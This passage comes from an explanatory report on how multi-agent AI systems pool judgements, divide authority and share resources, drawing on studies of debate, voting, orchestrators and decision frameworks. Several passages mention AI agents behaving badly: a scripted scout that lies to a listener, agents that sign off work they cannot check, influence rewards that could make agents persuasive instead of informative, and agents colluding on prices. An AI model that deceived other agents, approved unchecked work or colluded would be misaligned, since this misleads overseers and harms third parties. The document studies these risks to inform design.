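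Agents running newer models merged most of what they proposed, but those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping to their own files, which left little for their changes to conflict with. Anthropic measured how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents, and the typical share was low for these two models. In terms of dependence theory, the agents solved their coordination problem by depending on each other less. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code heavily and merged most of their proposals.

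Merging measures how well the agents' work fitted together, but it is little evidence of whether the work was worth doing. All the games were bad, whatever the model, prompt or group size. They ran at speeds unsuited to human players, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games and concludes that the models still need a lot of human direction for this kind of work.

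## How agents pool judgements and why influence can spoil them

Several agents can also answer the same question instead of dividing a job. The fund might ask five agents whether a company will meet its profit forecast, and act on the answer most of them give. The vote can be more reliable than any single voter, as long as the agents tend to make different mistakes. Talking to each other first tends to make their mistakes more alike, but agents that never talk can't pass on a fact that only one of them has found.

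### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for voting comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem assumes that voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, that each is right with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

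Suppose each of five voters is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are, which happens with probability

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The group is therefore right 83.7 per cent of the time, and eleven such voters would be right 92.2 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 31.7 per cent of the time.

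These figures assume that the voters err independently. If the five 70-per-cent voters always err together, their majority is also right 70 per cent of the time, and adding more such voters would not help. If all five instead give the same answer on a random half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right 76.8 per cent of the time.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of voters. Let r be the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The average of n equally variable errors has a variance 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would have under independence, so the group is worth

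n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. Ten agents with r = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 1/r, which is 2.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes averaging, so it does not convert directly into the accuracy of a vote. The five voters who give the same answer half the time have r = 0.5 and an effective number of 1.67. Two independent voters who toss a coin when they disagree would be right only 70 per cent of the time, and the five do better than that. The effective number is a good warning against judging a group by its size, but it can't replace measuring how often the group is right.

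### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r for nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli scored their answers against the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones.

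The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single model scored 71.8 per cent, and on two other datasets the best one beat the whole panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent models would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

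Kohli chose many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that the human majority rejected. But the level of disagreement explained only about 7 per cent of the shortfall.

A panel can still be useful when its members' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a system that labels products in online shops using 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt. The average correlation between judges was 0.36, which made the 21 equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still did better than any single judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding another family therefore helps more than adding another prompt, though judges from different families were still far from independent.

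*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025; not the Kim of the scaling study) makes a much larger comparison, of how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that better models make more similar mistakes.

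The correlation r reflects how often two models fail on the same questions. The 60 per cent figure describes how often they pick the same wrong answer once both have failed, so it does not belong in the formula. Some of these matches may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option. The figure still matters for voting, because wrong votes often win when they go to the same option but seldom when they are spread over three.

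Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated hiring. Twenty employers each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would have excluded only 0.3 per cent. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, but anyone the models misjudged had little chance of a second opinion.

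Copies of a single model are more alike still. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) studied pairs of agents in which one hands its work to the other, across 18,000 test missions. When both agents ran the same Mistral model, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions on which at least one failed. The hand-over may explain part of this, since the second agent works with what the first passes on. But replacing one copy with a different model weakened the association between the two agents' failures, so sharing a model also explains part of it. Using a replacement from a different company made no further difference. Shared failures matter for checking as well as voting, because developers often have one copy of a model review the work of another.

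Anthropic has seen copies of its models make the same choices with almost no guidance. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Over half of a group that had to build "something impressive" chose either a program that draws images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Choosing the same title does no harm, but the agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures that they could have warned each other about. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

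### Debate against a plain vote

In a multi-agent debate, the agents usually answer separately first and vote at the end. If the debate produces a better answer than a single agent does, the improvement could come from either the discussion or the vote.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) used 23 small open models to separate the effect of debate from the effect of having more answers. For each model, it compared a three-round debate among three copies, which produces nine answers, with a vote over nine answers that the model gave separately.

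| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate outperformed a single answer wherever there was room for improvement, but voting gained about as much. The only statistically significant difference between debate and voting was on common-sense questions, where voting did better. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly for reading.

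During the debates, agents switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong, and nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Teams of different models overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of copies of one model. Even so, three-model teams scored about one percentage point lower than a vote over the same number of separate answers (nine) from the same three models.

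A technical fault could easily have made debate look worse than it was. Long transcripts had exceeded some models' input limits without triggering a warning. Before Ferreira and colleagues corrected this, debate appeared to be 1.8 points behind voting. Other studies that found debate harmful may have the same problem.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why discussion adds so little. In its model, an agent's belief is a tally of points for each possible answer, and the agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. If an agent has seven points for the right answer and three for the wrong one, it answers correctly with probability 0.7. It reads five answers from similar agents and adds a point for each. On average, 3.5 of the five are right, so the right answer now has 10.5 of the 15 points, which is still a 0.7 share.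 A particular agent may become more or less accurate over a debate, but its expected accuracy stays the same in every round. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

By contrast, if five agents answer independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 83.7 per cent of the time. Experiments by Choi and colleagues fit this account. Across seven benchmarks, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family averaged 72 per cent accuracy alone, 74 per cent in the best of nine debate formats with five agents, and 77 per cent when the five agents voted before any debate.

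The argument depends on the assumption that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. If agents can recognise sound reasoning, they should move towards the truth on average, and discussion would help. Choi and colleagues improved debates by giving correct answers more influence than incorrect ones. Whether debate is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how well the agents can judge each other's reasoning.

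Small models appear to conform too readily when they debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model debate hard mathematics and science questions, and compared them with copies that revised their answers alone. In the worst configuration, agents adopted the most common answer among their peers 85.5 per cent of the time. On up to 32.3 per cent of questions, the final vote rejected a correct answer that at least one agent had produced. Agents conformed heavily even when each saw only two others' answers. Revising alone was at least as accurate as debate and used between a third and a half as many tokens. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones may conform less.

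People influence each other in a similar way, even when they exchange only numbers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders took place in Switzerland in 2006. The students took part in groups of 12, each in a separate cubicle. They gave five successive estimates for each question and earned money for accurate ones. Between estimates they saw either nothing, the group's average or everyone's estimates, depending on the question.

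Seeing other people's estimates strongly reduced the spread within a group but did not significantly reduce the group's collective error. The students nevertheless became more confident. A simple identity explains how individuals can improve while the group does not:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates.

Suppose a company's true profit is $100 million and two agents estimate $80 million and $110 million. Their average is $95 million, and the identity gives 25 = 250 − 225. After seeing each other's figures, the agents move to $92 million and $98 million. Both estimates are now closer to the truth, but the average is still $95 million, and the identity becomes 25 = 34 − 9. The true figure used to lie between the two estimates and is now above both, yet the fund would see two agents in close agreement.

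Influence does not always have this effect. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that predicting how influence affects a crowd's accuracy requires knowing both how much a few people dominate the network and how the first estimates are distributed.

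### What isolated agents miss

In all the debates above, every agent had the same information about the question, so these debates did not test whether discussion helps agents that hold different evidence.

Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option. Other facts, each known to only one agent, showed that the other option was better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In the fund's case, every agent might know that a company's sales are rising, but only the filings agent has read that its largest customer is leaving, and only the news agent knows that a factory has closed.

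Each model went through 400 episodes in which the agents discussed the choice and then voted. The baseline was a single agent that received all the facts, and it chose the better option almost every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose it about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. With 400 episodes, chance could move these figures by about five points at most.

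Most of the groups did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Condorcet's theorem predicts poor majority decisions when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, as an agent that sees mainly the shared facts is here. Voting without discussion would not change what each agent knows. Discussion could have corrected the problem but mostly didn't. Similarly, the agents in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's split-evidence test seldom mentioned everything they knew. In human groups, people with unshared facts often fail to mention them or stop pressing them once a consensus has formed.

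A second experiment by Anthropic shows that trusting other agents more is not a safe remedy. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the listener was not warned that any scout might lie. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict honest scouts' reports.

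Anthropic compared the models with a simple policy that averaged all the reports and another that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still got about 85 per cent of its routing decisions right, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

The fund could respond to the hidden-profile result by telling its agents to take every report seriously, even one that no other agent supports. They would then listen to the filings agent's warning about the departing customer, but also to a lying scout. If the fund instead tells them to discount any report that most of the group does not share, they will ignore both. Anthropic concludes that a single level of trust can't fix one failure without making the other worse.

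A report stands alone for different reasons in the two cases. The news agent doesn't mention the departing customer because it hasn't read the filing, so its silence is no evidence against the warning. The honest scouts have looked at the same part of the world as the liar and report something different. A good listener therefore has to consider whether the other agents could have known, and how often this source has been right before. Mythos 5 had the best results on both tests, which suggests that models can learn to distinguish the cases and don't have to sacrifice one ability for the other.

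People have outside help with this. Anthropic points to reputations, to courts that discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness, and to peer review. Agents mostly have nothing equivalent, so an agent that misled one group can join another that has no record of it.

### Exploring apart and checking together

Isolation can also slow a long search, because an agent working alone never learns of another's progress. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents without assigned roles share files as they worked on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A team solved as many problems as a group of independent agents four times its size. On another task, to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits, four communicating agents produced a program of 1,957 bytes. The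 best result from four independent agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461 bytes. But independent agents sometimes did better when computation was scarce or when there was no clear measure of progress.

Both tasks let an agent test whether a colleague's idea works. Zou (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, directly examined how much such tests matter, using teams that learned from earlier problems how to organise their discussions. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the teams averaged 66.7 per cent. Their strongest member, working alone, scored 48.8 per cent, and 58.7 per cent when given as much computation as the whole team. Picking a correct answer whenever any member had one would have given 59.0 per cent, so the teams must have found some answers that no member reached alone. Across eight benchmarks, teams gained more where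 it was easier to tell correct reasoning from incorrect (a rank correlation of 0.90). Eight benchmarks is a small sample, but the pattern fits the assumption that the martingale argument depends on.

Mathematical proofs suit this kind of teamwork because a gap in a proof is usually easier to recognise than to avoid. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, built a prover that keeps the search for ideas separate from the checking. They start from the observation that agents that collaborate from the beginning tend to settle into one line of reasoning, which they call an idea basin, and stay there even if it leads nowhere. Their prover has two phases:

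1. Agents explore alternative approaches to the problem, so that the search does not end with the first plausible idea.
2. When an approach produces a promising answer, a team of agents checks it. Every promising answer gets such a check.

The first phase preserves the differences between agents, which make several attempts more valuable than one. The second lets agents influence each other where there is something definite to examine.

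Other provers follow a similar order, which *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes in more detail. Agents first develop and test several strategies. A "readiness gate" lets a strategy through only when it is concrete enough to support a proof. The system then divides the proof into sections and records which sections rely on which others, so that agents can write independent sections in parallel. If a section fails review, agents can retry it without disturbing the rest. Finally, a verifier checks the assembled proof. If it rejects the proof, the agents revise some sections or the outline. They return to exploring strategies only when the current one no longer looks credible.

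Instructions to agents can also preserve their independence. *Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics* (2026), a paper about an optimisation method, includes a prompt for a proof search with up to 64 agents. The prompt tells the main agent not to reveal the favoured approach to most of the others in the early rounds. Under these instructions, agents should exchange ideas only after each approach has developed enough to show its strengths and gaps.

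The fund's agents could follow the first phase by committing to separate profit estimates. The second phase would work less well for them because, although they can check whether a customer is leaving, nobody can check a forecast of next year's profit until next year.

Lattimer and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to test their prover on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. The ranges in the table are standard 95 per cent confidence intervals for samples of this size.

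| Set-up | Problems solved | Success rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 8 of 23 | 35% | 19–55% |
| Team of four | 13 of 23 | 57% | 37–74% |
| Phased organisation | 18 of 23 | 78% | 58–90% |

The ten-problem gap between independent agents and the phased organisation is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that phases improve on an ordinary team is weaker, because those two set-ups differ by only five problems. Even in the most favourable case, where the phased organisation solved everything the team solved and five problems more, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The best structure also depends on the task. In a separate experiment, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as several teams, and the better structure for a given task gained up to 13 percentage points.

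The amount of computation each set-up uses matters as much as sample size. Exploring several approaches and then assigning a team to every promising answer can take far more computation than a few separate attempts, and independent agents would also solve more problems if they had more attempts. In Park and colleagues' experiments, for example, independent agents matched a communicating team once there were four times as many of them. The most informative test of the phased prover would give all three set-ups the same number of tokens and use several times as many problems. It should also include checkers that run on a different model, since checkers that are copies of the explorers may overlook the gaps the explorers left.

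## Giving some agents authority over others

Lattimer and colleagues' prover keeps agents apart at first and later lets them check each other's work. A designer can also control which agents make decisions for the group, which agents must carry them out, and whether these roles can change during the work.

Martin and Barber's decision-making frameworks describe such choices precisely, using a set D of deciders, a set G of goals and a set C of agents that carry out the decisions. Suppose the fund's filings agent f, news agent n and modelling agent m must each write one section of the company analysis, and call these tasks goals 1, 2 and 3.

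- If each agent decides alone, there are three frameworks. The first has D = {f}, G = {1} and C = {f}, and the other two follow the same pattern.
- If the modelling agent is the master, there is a single framework with D = {m}, G = {1, 2, 3} and both f and n in C.
- If the agents decide by consensus, there is again a single framework, with D = C = {f, n, m} and G = {1, 2, 3}.

Each goal can belong to only one framework at a time, because otherwise nobody could tell whose decision counts. An agent can belong to several frameworks, so the modelling agent could direct the valuation while taking orders about the timetable. The notation also represents an agent's goal separately from the arrangement for pursuing it, so if the modelling agent stops responding, the filings agent still has its section to write and can continue alone.

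### Radars on three ships

Martin and Barber tested five frameworks in a simulation of the naval radar task. Three ships each had a radar and an agent that set the radar's frequency. Radars on similar frequencies interfered with each other, and the interference was stronger when the ships were closer together. The three ships were spaced evenly around a fourth, which had a weaker radar that no agent controlled. Martin and Barber measured performance as the average interference to the agents' radars, so lower scores were better.

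The situations varied in whether the agents could communicate, whether they could sense the other radars' positions, whether interference went in every direction or only north, and which of nine distances separated the ships from the centre. Martin and Barber ran every framework 200 times in each of the 72 resulting situations, for a total of 72,000 runs, and then repeated the comparison with larger groups.

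| Framework | Share of situations where it was best, three agents | Share of situations where it was best, eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent decides for its own radar | 44% | 31% |
| One master decides for all | 4% | 6% |
| All agents decide by consensus | 13% | 21% |
| A master with followers, and other agents deciding alone | 13% | 3% |
| A consensus group alongside another arrangement | 0% | 4% |
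| No clear winner | 26% | 36% |

No framework was best in every situation. Agents that decided alone did best most often, but probably more because of the choice of situations than because of the merits of working alone. In half of the 72 situations the agents could not communicate, so a master's orders and a consensus group's votes never arrived. Martin and Barber themselves contrast local decisions when communication was down with consensus when it was up. A fleet with reliable radios would face a different mix of situations, so the shares in the table would change.

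The frameworks also differed in speed. An agent deciding alone could change its frequency in one step of the simulation. A master needed two steps, because its orders had to reach the followers, and a consensus group needed three, for proposing, voting and acting. But consensus gave the group several plans to choose from and let agents correct each other's information about the radars' locations.

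Part of the difference between the frameworks may come from how the agents searched rather than from who was in charge. Agents deciding for themselves sometimes accepted a frequency that made interference up to 15 per cent worse, because this could lead to a better solution later, while masters accepted only improvements.

### Changing who decides

If the best framework varies, agents might do better by switching between frameworks as their situation changes. Martin and Barber's agents rated each possible switch by the formula

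desirability = feasibility × (benefit − cost).

The benefit is the expected improvement in performance. The cost is the messages needed to make the switch plus a penalty for leaving the current arrangement. Feasibility is 1 if the agents involved can communicate and 0 if they can't. If switching to consensus has a benefit of 0.4 and a cost of 0.1, its desirability is 0.3 when communication works, and an agent will propose it unless another switch scores higher. When communication is down, its desirability is 0 and the agents keep their current arrangement.

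To test this, Martin and Barber generated 20 random scenarios, each a sequence of 27 situations, and reset all the radar frequencies whenever the situation changed. They compared the adaptive agents with groups that kept one of the five frameworks throughout and with a group that switched frameworks at random. The adaptive agents had the least interference in all 20 scenarios. Since they also beat the group that switched at random, their advantage came from which frameworks they chose rather than from switching alone.

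The adaptive agents had an unusual advantage, though, because Martin and Barber gave them records of how every framework had performed in every situation in the first experiment. A group with that knowledge is almost certain to win if switching frameworks has no drawbacks, so the main finding is that the drawbacks were small enough to make switching worthwhile. This was partly because each situation lasted far longer than a change of framework took. In further experiments, a simple set of rules produced results similar to those from the full records, which makes the method more practical.

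Martin and Barber expect changing frameworks to help where situations change during normal operation, where the changes are slow enough for agents to respond, and where different situations favor different frameworks by a useful margin. They warn against using their results to choose a framework for a particular situation, since a clumsy negotiation procedure could make consensus the worst choice everywhere. Their agents were identical, shared one aim and worked without people. Switching would probably take more work for language-model agents, because a new decision-maker has to read what the others have learned before it can direct them.

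The fund might also object to the rules for switching. A radar agent needs the others' agreement to set up a shared framework, but it can dissolve one just by notifying them and accepting a penalty. This is harmless when every agent aims to reduce interference. But a fund that put an orchestrator in charge for legal reasons would not want its news agent to leave the arrangement because that agent expected better results alone.

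### Contingency theory

Martin and Barber started from contingency theory, which management researchers developed in the 1960s to explain why successful companies are organised so differently. According to the theory, there is no single best way to organise, but some ways are better than others, and the best way depends on the organisation's environment.

These claims are of little use unless we know which circumstances favour which organisation. Martin and Barber collected several rules about this from earlier research. Decentralised decisions are faster when agents can work in parallel. They also do well when agents share few resources, while centralised decisions do well when agents share many. Another rule is that centralised systems are better at simple tasks and distributed ones at complex tasks. This last rule fits poorly with Kim and colleagues' results, which differed sharply between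 finance and Minecraft tasks even though the tasks were about equally complex.

Lattimer and colleagues argue that contingency theory applies to AI agents too. In ProgramLab, their experiment with ten agents, neither the single group nor the separate teams did best on every task. The better structure gained at most 13 percentage points, so a designer who picks the wrong one will usually lose less than that. The result matches the radar simulation in a much more modern setting, but it doesn't yet give the fund a rule for choosing a structure for a new kind of analysis.

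Such rules are easier to find with agents. Lattimer and colleagues point out that a developer can roll agents back, replay them and copy them to try an alternative, whereas an employer can't have the same staff do a project twice under different managers with no memory of the first attempt. The fund can run last year's analyses with and without an orchestrator, then compare both sets of results with what happened to the companies it analysed.

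The choice between a hierarchy and another arrangement can depend on whether time or tokens matter more. *Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes a simulation called RoboTeam in which four arrangements of agents completed similar numbers of tasks using several robot arms. A single agent used fewer tokens than the hierarchical and decentralised teams, but took longer. A factory that pays for idle machines might reasonably choose one of those teams, while a laboratory that pays for tokens might choose the single agent.

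Whether to put one agent in charge of others also depends on what else the money could buy. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams in which a lead agent hands parts of a programming job to subagents. It tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four settings, GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests comparing a team with a single agent that reasons for longer.

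### Authority on paper

In the radar simulation, a follower obeys because the program either forces it to or penalises it for disobeying. A language-model orchestrator's authority often comes from a sentence in a prompt, which may not be enough to change how the group works. *Inside an Agent Team* summarises a study of 1,902 programming runs that recorded every message between agents and every file they read or wrote. Naming one agent the coordinator did not make it a centre of communication or reliably make the group more successful. This may also be why having a "CEO" made so little difference to Anthropic's game-building groups.

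The structure of the work mattered more. When agents shared a specification, most of them were in contact with each other, while agents in a pipeline mainly dealt with their neighbours. The number of direct messages grew almost with the square of the team's size, partly because agents began by introducing themselves to each other. This growth levelled off in the largest teams as agents switched to messaging everyone at once.

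Agents can also divide work sensibly with nobody in charge. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes four agents whose instructions let them divide the work themselves. One came to specialise in gathering food and supplies, another made tools and located the fortress they needed, and a third worked out how to reach the crystals they had to destroy before the final fight. Nineteen minutes into the game, one agent warned the others about a quirk in the crafting software. All four agents used its fix, which appeared in 655 of their programs.

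The same group did some of the checking that designers usually assign to an orchestrator. When one agent reported returning with valuable items a second after it had burned to death, a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. This example comes from one group playing one game, and such an obvious contradiction is easier to catch than a wrong growth rate. Still, it shows that agents can influence each other usefully when none of them has the right to give orders.

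An agent can also have the authority to approve work without the ability to judge it. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) gave groups of four or five agents a bug to fix in real software. Each agent acted for a different person and held some of the evidence and some of the authority to approve the change. The groups' changes passed their own review, approval and testing far more often than they passed the benchmark's tests. Some groups produced correct fixes without ever completing the approvals.

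An approval shows the fund that a step took place, but it is much weaker evidence that the work is right. If the filings agent has to sign off the valuation but can't follow the calculations, its approval adds delay and false confidence. The authority to block work is most useful when the agent holding it has the evidence to find faults in that work, or a test it can run.

### Learning to influence

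Designers usually fix who influences whom. An older line of research let agents learn it, by rewarding them for changing what other agents do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked with agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Each influencing agent k received αe + βc, where e is its reward from the game, c is its influence on the others, and α and β set the weight of each. The influence term is

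c = Σ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ],

summed over every other agent j. Here aₖ is the action k took, aⱼ is j's next action and sⱼ is the state as j sees it. The first distribution gives the probabilities of j's next actions in light of what k did. The second gives their average over all the things k might have done instead, weighted by how likely k was to do them. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second and is zero when they are the same.

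Suppose k either moves or stays still, with equal probability. If k moves, j heads north with probability 0.9, and if k stays still, j heads north with probability 0.1. On average j heads north half the time. When k moves, its influence is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits.

If j took no notice of k, both distributions would be the same and k would earn nothing.

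Jaques and colleagues tested agents rewarded for influencing other agents in two games. In these games, agents gather apples, and each does better in the short run by leaving the cooperative work to others. In both games, groups with influence-seeking agents eventually collected significantly more apples than groups of ordinary learning agents. They also collected more than groups whose agents could see each other's actions but were not rewarded for influence.

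Recordings from one game showed how this could work. An influence-seeking agent had learned to move only when going after an apple and to stand still otherwise. Its neighbour could not see the apple but could infer from the movement that one was nearby. Jaques and colleagues compare this signal to the dance honeybees use to direct each other to food.

The formula doesn't account for whether the influence does any good. If k's movement had led j away from the apples with the same probabilities, k would still have received 0.531 bits. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that the outcome may depend on the game and the balance between the two rewards.

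They argue that the problem disappears when agents influence each other through messages. The listener learns its actions only from the game's reward, so it learns to ignore messages that don't help it. In one game, the best results came from training the speaker's messages on influence alone, with no game reward.

The argument is reasonable, but the listener is protected only on average. A speaker that is right nine times in ten is worth listening to, even though its wrong messages can still mislead. The protection also depends on long experience with the same speakers, whereas a language-model agent typically first encounters the other agents in a prompt. The small models in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates often adopted the majority's answer whether or not it helped them. Rewarding such agents for influence could easily teach them to be persuasive instead of informative.

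### What an orchestrator costs

When a group of language-model agents has a formal authority, it is usually an orchestrator. The orchestrator can check the other agents' work, which modestly reduced factual errors in Kim and colleagues' experiments. It can also make choices that have to be consistent, such as the discount rate for a set of valuations. And the fund's analyst can correct the whole group by correcting the orchestrator.

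When an orchestrator makes a choice for every agent, their work is consistent, but a wrong choice affects all of it. Suppose ten agents each value one company, and each has a 5 per cent chance of picking an unsuitable discount rate, independently of the others. About 60 per cent of batches of ten valuations will have no such error, and practically none will have all ten wrong. If an orchestrator picks the rate for everyone and errs just as often, 95 per cent of batches will be free of the error, but every valuation in the other 5 per cent will be wrong. The orchestrator's errors are also harder to notice because all the valuations use the same rate, whereas different rates would have prompted someone to ask why they differed.

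Computer scientists have long known of this trade-off in networks of machines. *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that centralised and decentralised groups of language models have the different weaknesses that the theory of such networks predicts. If a leader fails, everything that relies on it can fail too. Agents without a leader are more likely to overwrite each other's files or do the same job twice.

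This makes it important which agent gets the authority, and the most capable one is not necessarily the best choice. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) presents an economic model of workers who learn from their own work how to judge their colleagues' work. In the model, the best contract gives more authority to evaluate others to the workers whom the principal can monitor most easily. The model assumes that workers need an incentive to make an effort, which may not be true of language models. But a similar argument applies to the fund. If its analyst can check the filings agent's claims against a public document but can't check the modelling agent's claims at all, there is a case for letting the filings agent review the others.

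An orchestrator can also hold up the group. Mieczkowski and Collins's team found that the benefit of adding agents follows classical laws of distributed computing, which depend on the structure of the task. The best known law of this kind is Amdahl's. If a share p of the work can be divided among n agents and the rest has to be done in sequence, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

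Suppose a job would take one agent 100 minutes, and 20 of those minutes go to planning and combining results, which only the orchestrator can do. If four workers split the rest evenly, the job takes 20 + 80/4 = 40 minutes. Adding more workers can't bring it below 20 minutes.

That is still too optimistic, because the orchestrator has to read what each worker sends back. If reading takes two minutes per worker, the job takes 48 minutes with four workers and about 45 with six. With ten it takes 48 again, so adding the last four workers slows the job down.

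Letting the other agents decide more for themselves can relieve the orchestrator. But the robotics researcher Matthew Johnson and his colleagues argued in 2012 that more autonomy does not necessarily improve joint activity. For example, if the filings agent may choose its own definition of profit, it will finish sooner and ask fewer questions, but the modelling agent may then combine that profit figure with others that use a different definition. This would make the valuation worse, and the orchestrator may have to spend the time it saved on finding out why.

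A better remedy may be to divide authority by the kind of decision. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LATTE that does this. A lead agent first lists the tasks and records which ones depend on others. It can then assign tasks to four workers, take tasks back and change the list. The workers can also claim tasks without waiting for an assignment, and they can propose new ones.

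Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues compared LATTE with leaderless groups, strict hierarchies and fixed plans on several collaborative tasks. LATTE was at least as accurate and used fewer tokens and less time. Its agents also had fewer conflicts over files and duplicated less work. In the fund, the orchestrator would decide that the valuation must wait for the revenue figure, while the filings and news agents would decide between themselves which of them fetches it.

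## Shared resources and markets: wasteful independence and harmful cooperation

The agents in a LATTE team all work on the same job, whereas agents with different owners each pursue their own goals and may share only a road, a database or a market. The fund's filings agent, for example, searches the regulator's database at the same time as agents from rival funds. It doesn't need their help, but their requests slow down its own. All of these agents would benefit if they agreed to take turns, but if they agreed on what to pay for shares, they would benefit at someone else's expense.

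### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists measure the waste from uncoordinated choices with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses for itself and none can do better by changing only its own choice. A ratio of 1 means that independence wastes nothing.

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Drivers travel from a suburb to a train station by one of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do.

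The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so every driver takes it, and every trip lasts an hour. If only a share x took the narrow road, the average trip would last

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 hours.

This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. With the even split, half the drivers save 30 minutes and the other half lose nothing. But the split doesn't last, because a driver on the wide road can save almost half an hour by switching and has no reason to consider the delay this causes other drivers. A toll on the narrow road worth half an hour of a driver's time would make the even split stable.

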